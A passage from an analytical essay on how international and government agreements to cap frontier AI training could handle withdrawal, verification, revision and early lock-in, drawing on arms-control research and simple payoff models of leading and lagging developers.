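States usually insist on some way out of a treaty. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none set specific criteria for ending the treaty itself. The agreements mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. Some, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, require that state to explain which extraordinary events made it leave, which gives the others some information. But states can disagree about whether the explanation is good enough, and the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

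For a cap on AI training, Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, the signatories could then leave in time to stay ahead.

Requiring notice does little by itself to deter a leader from leaving. If the loss of 5 builds up evenly over a two-year agreement, a High developer that gives four months' notice on the first day still avoids five-sixths of it, or about 4.2. The notice mainly gives the others time to react, and it reveals which developer thinks it is ahead.

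An agreement could raise the penalty for leaving by requiring a deposit that a departing party forfeits, or by cutting off that party's access to chips or markets. But the temptation to leave grows with a party's lead. Forethought points out that sanctions and a damaged reputation would do little to deter a state that could gain decisive power over all others by breaking the agreement. It suggests that rivals grow at the same pace, so that neither can ever gain that much from a single breach, but this requires each to know the other's capabilities.

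Oversight rules may also work better if they don't try to cover every case. *Contracting with Escape Clauses* (2023) studies a firm that privately learns how costly its obligations are and can invoke a clause that voids the original terms and brings a new offer. A contract that tries to cover every case may treat the firms with the highest costs the same as others, and the new offer can suit them better, so the authority can do better by leaving some cases open. In AI, a High developer would be quick to claim that its case was exceptional, so the clause would need to require evidence of the cost as well as a claim.

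### Why arms control is rare

Most of these tools require checking what the parties are doing, and that can itself make an agreement unacceptable. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting side a military advantage, but sometimes no level of inspection does both.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, τ the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt, k the cost of trying, and G the gain from being armed. Let S be the total benefit of the deal. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state can be trusted only if

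[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the most a party can expect to lose by cheating, since the other party finds out about every successful attempt and any failed attempt it detects. The right side is what the cheating party can expect to gain.

With invented figures of λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, G = 8 and S = 1, monitoring has to detect at least two-thirds of failed attempts. At exactly two-thirds, the state that might arm must receive the whole benefit of the deal, so the inspecting state loses nothing by breaking it. If the inspections also reveal a weakness it could exploit, the inspecting state will break the deal.

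Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the problem caused. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the years after the Gulf War because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help. According to the documents, the problem came up in virtually every superpower negotiation.

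The comparison with AI has limits. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that some arms agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that they are equal and vulnerable, whereas a state that expects a lasting monopoly on AI may see no reason to hold back. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty can make agreement possible. But according to a New Books Network summary, this uncertainty comes from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, so the book offers only indirect support for agreeing before anyone knows who is ahead in AI.

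The Cold War pattern suggests starting AI agreements with limits that outsiders can check without entering a laboratory. Large data centres are easier to observe than a new training method, so parties may agree to cap computing power before they agree to cap research.

### How proposed AI agreements would change

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that includes a procedure for revising it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could amend it. Relaxing the thresholds would require consensus, and a conference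 would review the agreement after three years.

Keeping the council small makes changes easier, as Scher and colleagues intend. The consensus rule also makes the strict limits the default, the arrangement that works best for A and B. But a fixed threshold becomes looser over time, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computation. The most important revision may therefore be a tighter limit. If tightening also required both countries' consent, a country that had secretly improved its algorithms would have a reason to refuse.

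Even a council with full authority might struggle to enforce its decisions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building safeguards into AI chips while still allowing small clusters of chips without them. A country with its own chip industry could ignore a new limit on such clusters, so countries would have to keep renegotiating the limits and reach some form of consensus.

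Lifland and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, start with rules that the American government would impose on companies. They describe their four options as tentative:

| Option | How the restriction changes over time |
|---|---|
| A temporary pause in improving frontier models | It ends when the government has a better measure ready |
| Minimum shares of computing power for serving customers (such as 70%) and for published safety work (such as 25%) | The government adjusts the shares as it measures capabilities |
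| Only older models may automate AI research | Newer models become eligible as they age |
| A cap on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | The cap stays the same, but assessors' estimates change |

No developer has a veto over any of these, though the government would still need honest information. The second option addresses this by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used its safety allowance to make models more capable would then be helping its rivals, so auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

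The risk cap would respond best to new evidence, since a company could speed up whenever it had shown that doing so was safe. But it is also the option most exposed to bad judgement. Lifland and colleagues concede that estimates of risk are subjective, so the cap is less able to withstand an incompetent or malicious government.

### Do early rules lock in mistakes?

Parties that sign earlier know less about what they are regulating. The EU's threshold for training computation already shows that a number can stay in a rule after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. Such errors would be harder to correct in an agreement that is hard for any party to leave.

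Suppose there is a probability m that the stricter rules turn out to be a mistake and cost each developer 4, and that otherwise the payoffs are as before. Each developer then expects

2(1 − m) − 4m = 2 − 6m,

so both sign only if m is below one-third. If a review would cancel half of all mistakes before they did any harm, each expects 2 − 4m, and they can accept a risk of up to one-half. A review clause can therefore make agreement possible as well as safer.

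The parties cannot rely on a unanimous vote to repeal bad rules. If A found that the rules were failing and proposed to end them, B might suspect that A was High and wanted its lead back. A neutral reviewer would be more believable, though a party that was ahead would lobby the reviewer to call good rules a mistake.

Finke recommends a treaty that runs for a fixed period, during which an organisation founded at the start would specify when AI development could safely resume. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit in advance, and letting the parties agree to void a deal if a future AI model that they both trust judges it to have been unwise. It cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove.

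Waiting also has a drawback, because the parties learn nothing from a rule they never try. This is a reason to adopt narrow rules early, with a built-in review, rather than adopt permanent rules or wait longer.

### Is it still early?

For the models that exist in late 2026, it is too late to agree before anyone knows who is ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI know what their own unreleased systems can do, and everyone knows from METR's assessment roughly how much faster Anthropic is moving. The two companies may not know exactly how they compare, but smaller developers can be fairly sure they are behind both.

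Nobody yet knows who will lead in a generation of models that no company has begun to train. But the odds are no longer even. If a developer thinks it has a probability a of being High and its rival has a probability b, and the two are independent, it expects

4ab − 8a + 4b + 3

from signing. The table shows how confident it can be and still sign.

| Chance that the rival will be High | Signs if its own chance of being High is at most |
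|---|---|
| 75% | 100% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 0% | 37.5% |

A developer can thus be fairly confident of being High and still sign, provided it thinks its rival also has a good chance. But if A has an 80% chance of being High and B only 20%, A expects to lose about 2 and refuses. B expects to gain about 5.2, so it could pay A to consent if both accept these odds. In practice, A knows more about its own chances than B does and could exaggerate them to get a larger payment, so private information is again a problem, though a milder one.

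Countries may have longer than companies to reach an agreement. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have some chance of gaining control of 10,000 units of future resources, and the loser would keep 1. An equal split would give each country 5,000. If each extra unit is worth less to a country the more it already has, an even chance of winning is worth only as much as 100 guaranteed units. Both countries would still accept an equal split if one of them had a 92% chance of winning. A and B are more reluctant to agree because they value every unit of payoff equally.

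Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Either side could still be ahead in several years, though AI that speeds up research could make the American lead last. The parties could make the odds more even by starting a limit with a later generation of models, but the current rules would then stay in force for longer, during what may be the most dangerous period.

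Parties can agree more easily now on how to revise the limits than on the limits themselves. A leader can work out how a cap would affect its next training run, but it is much less able to predict whether a rule about who measures capabilities, or what majority can adjust a threshold, will help or hurt it over several generations of models.
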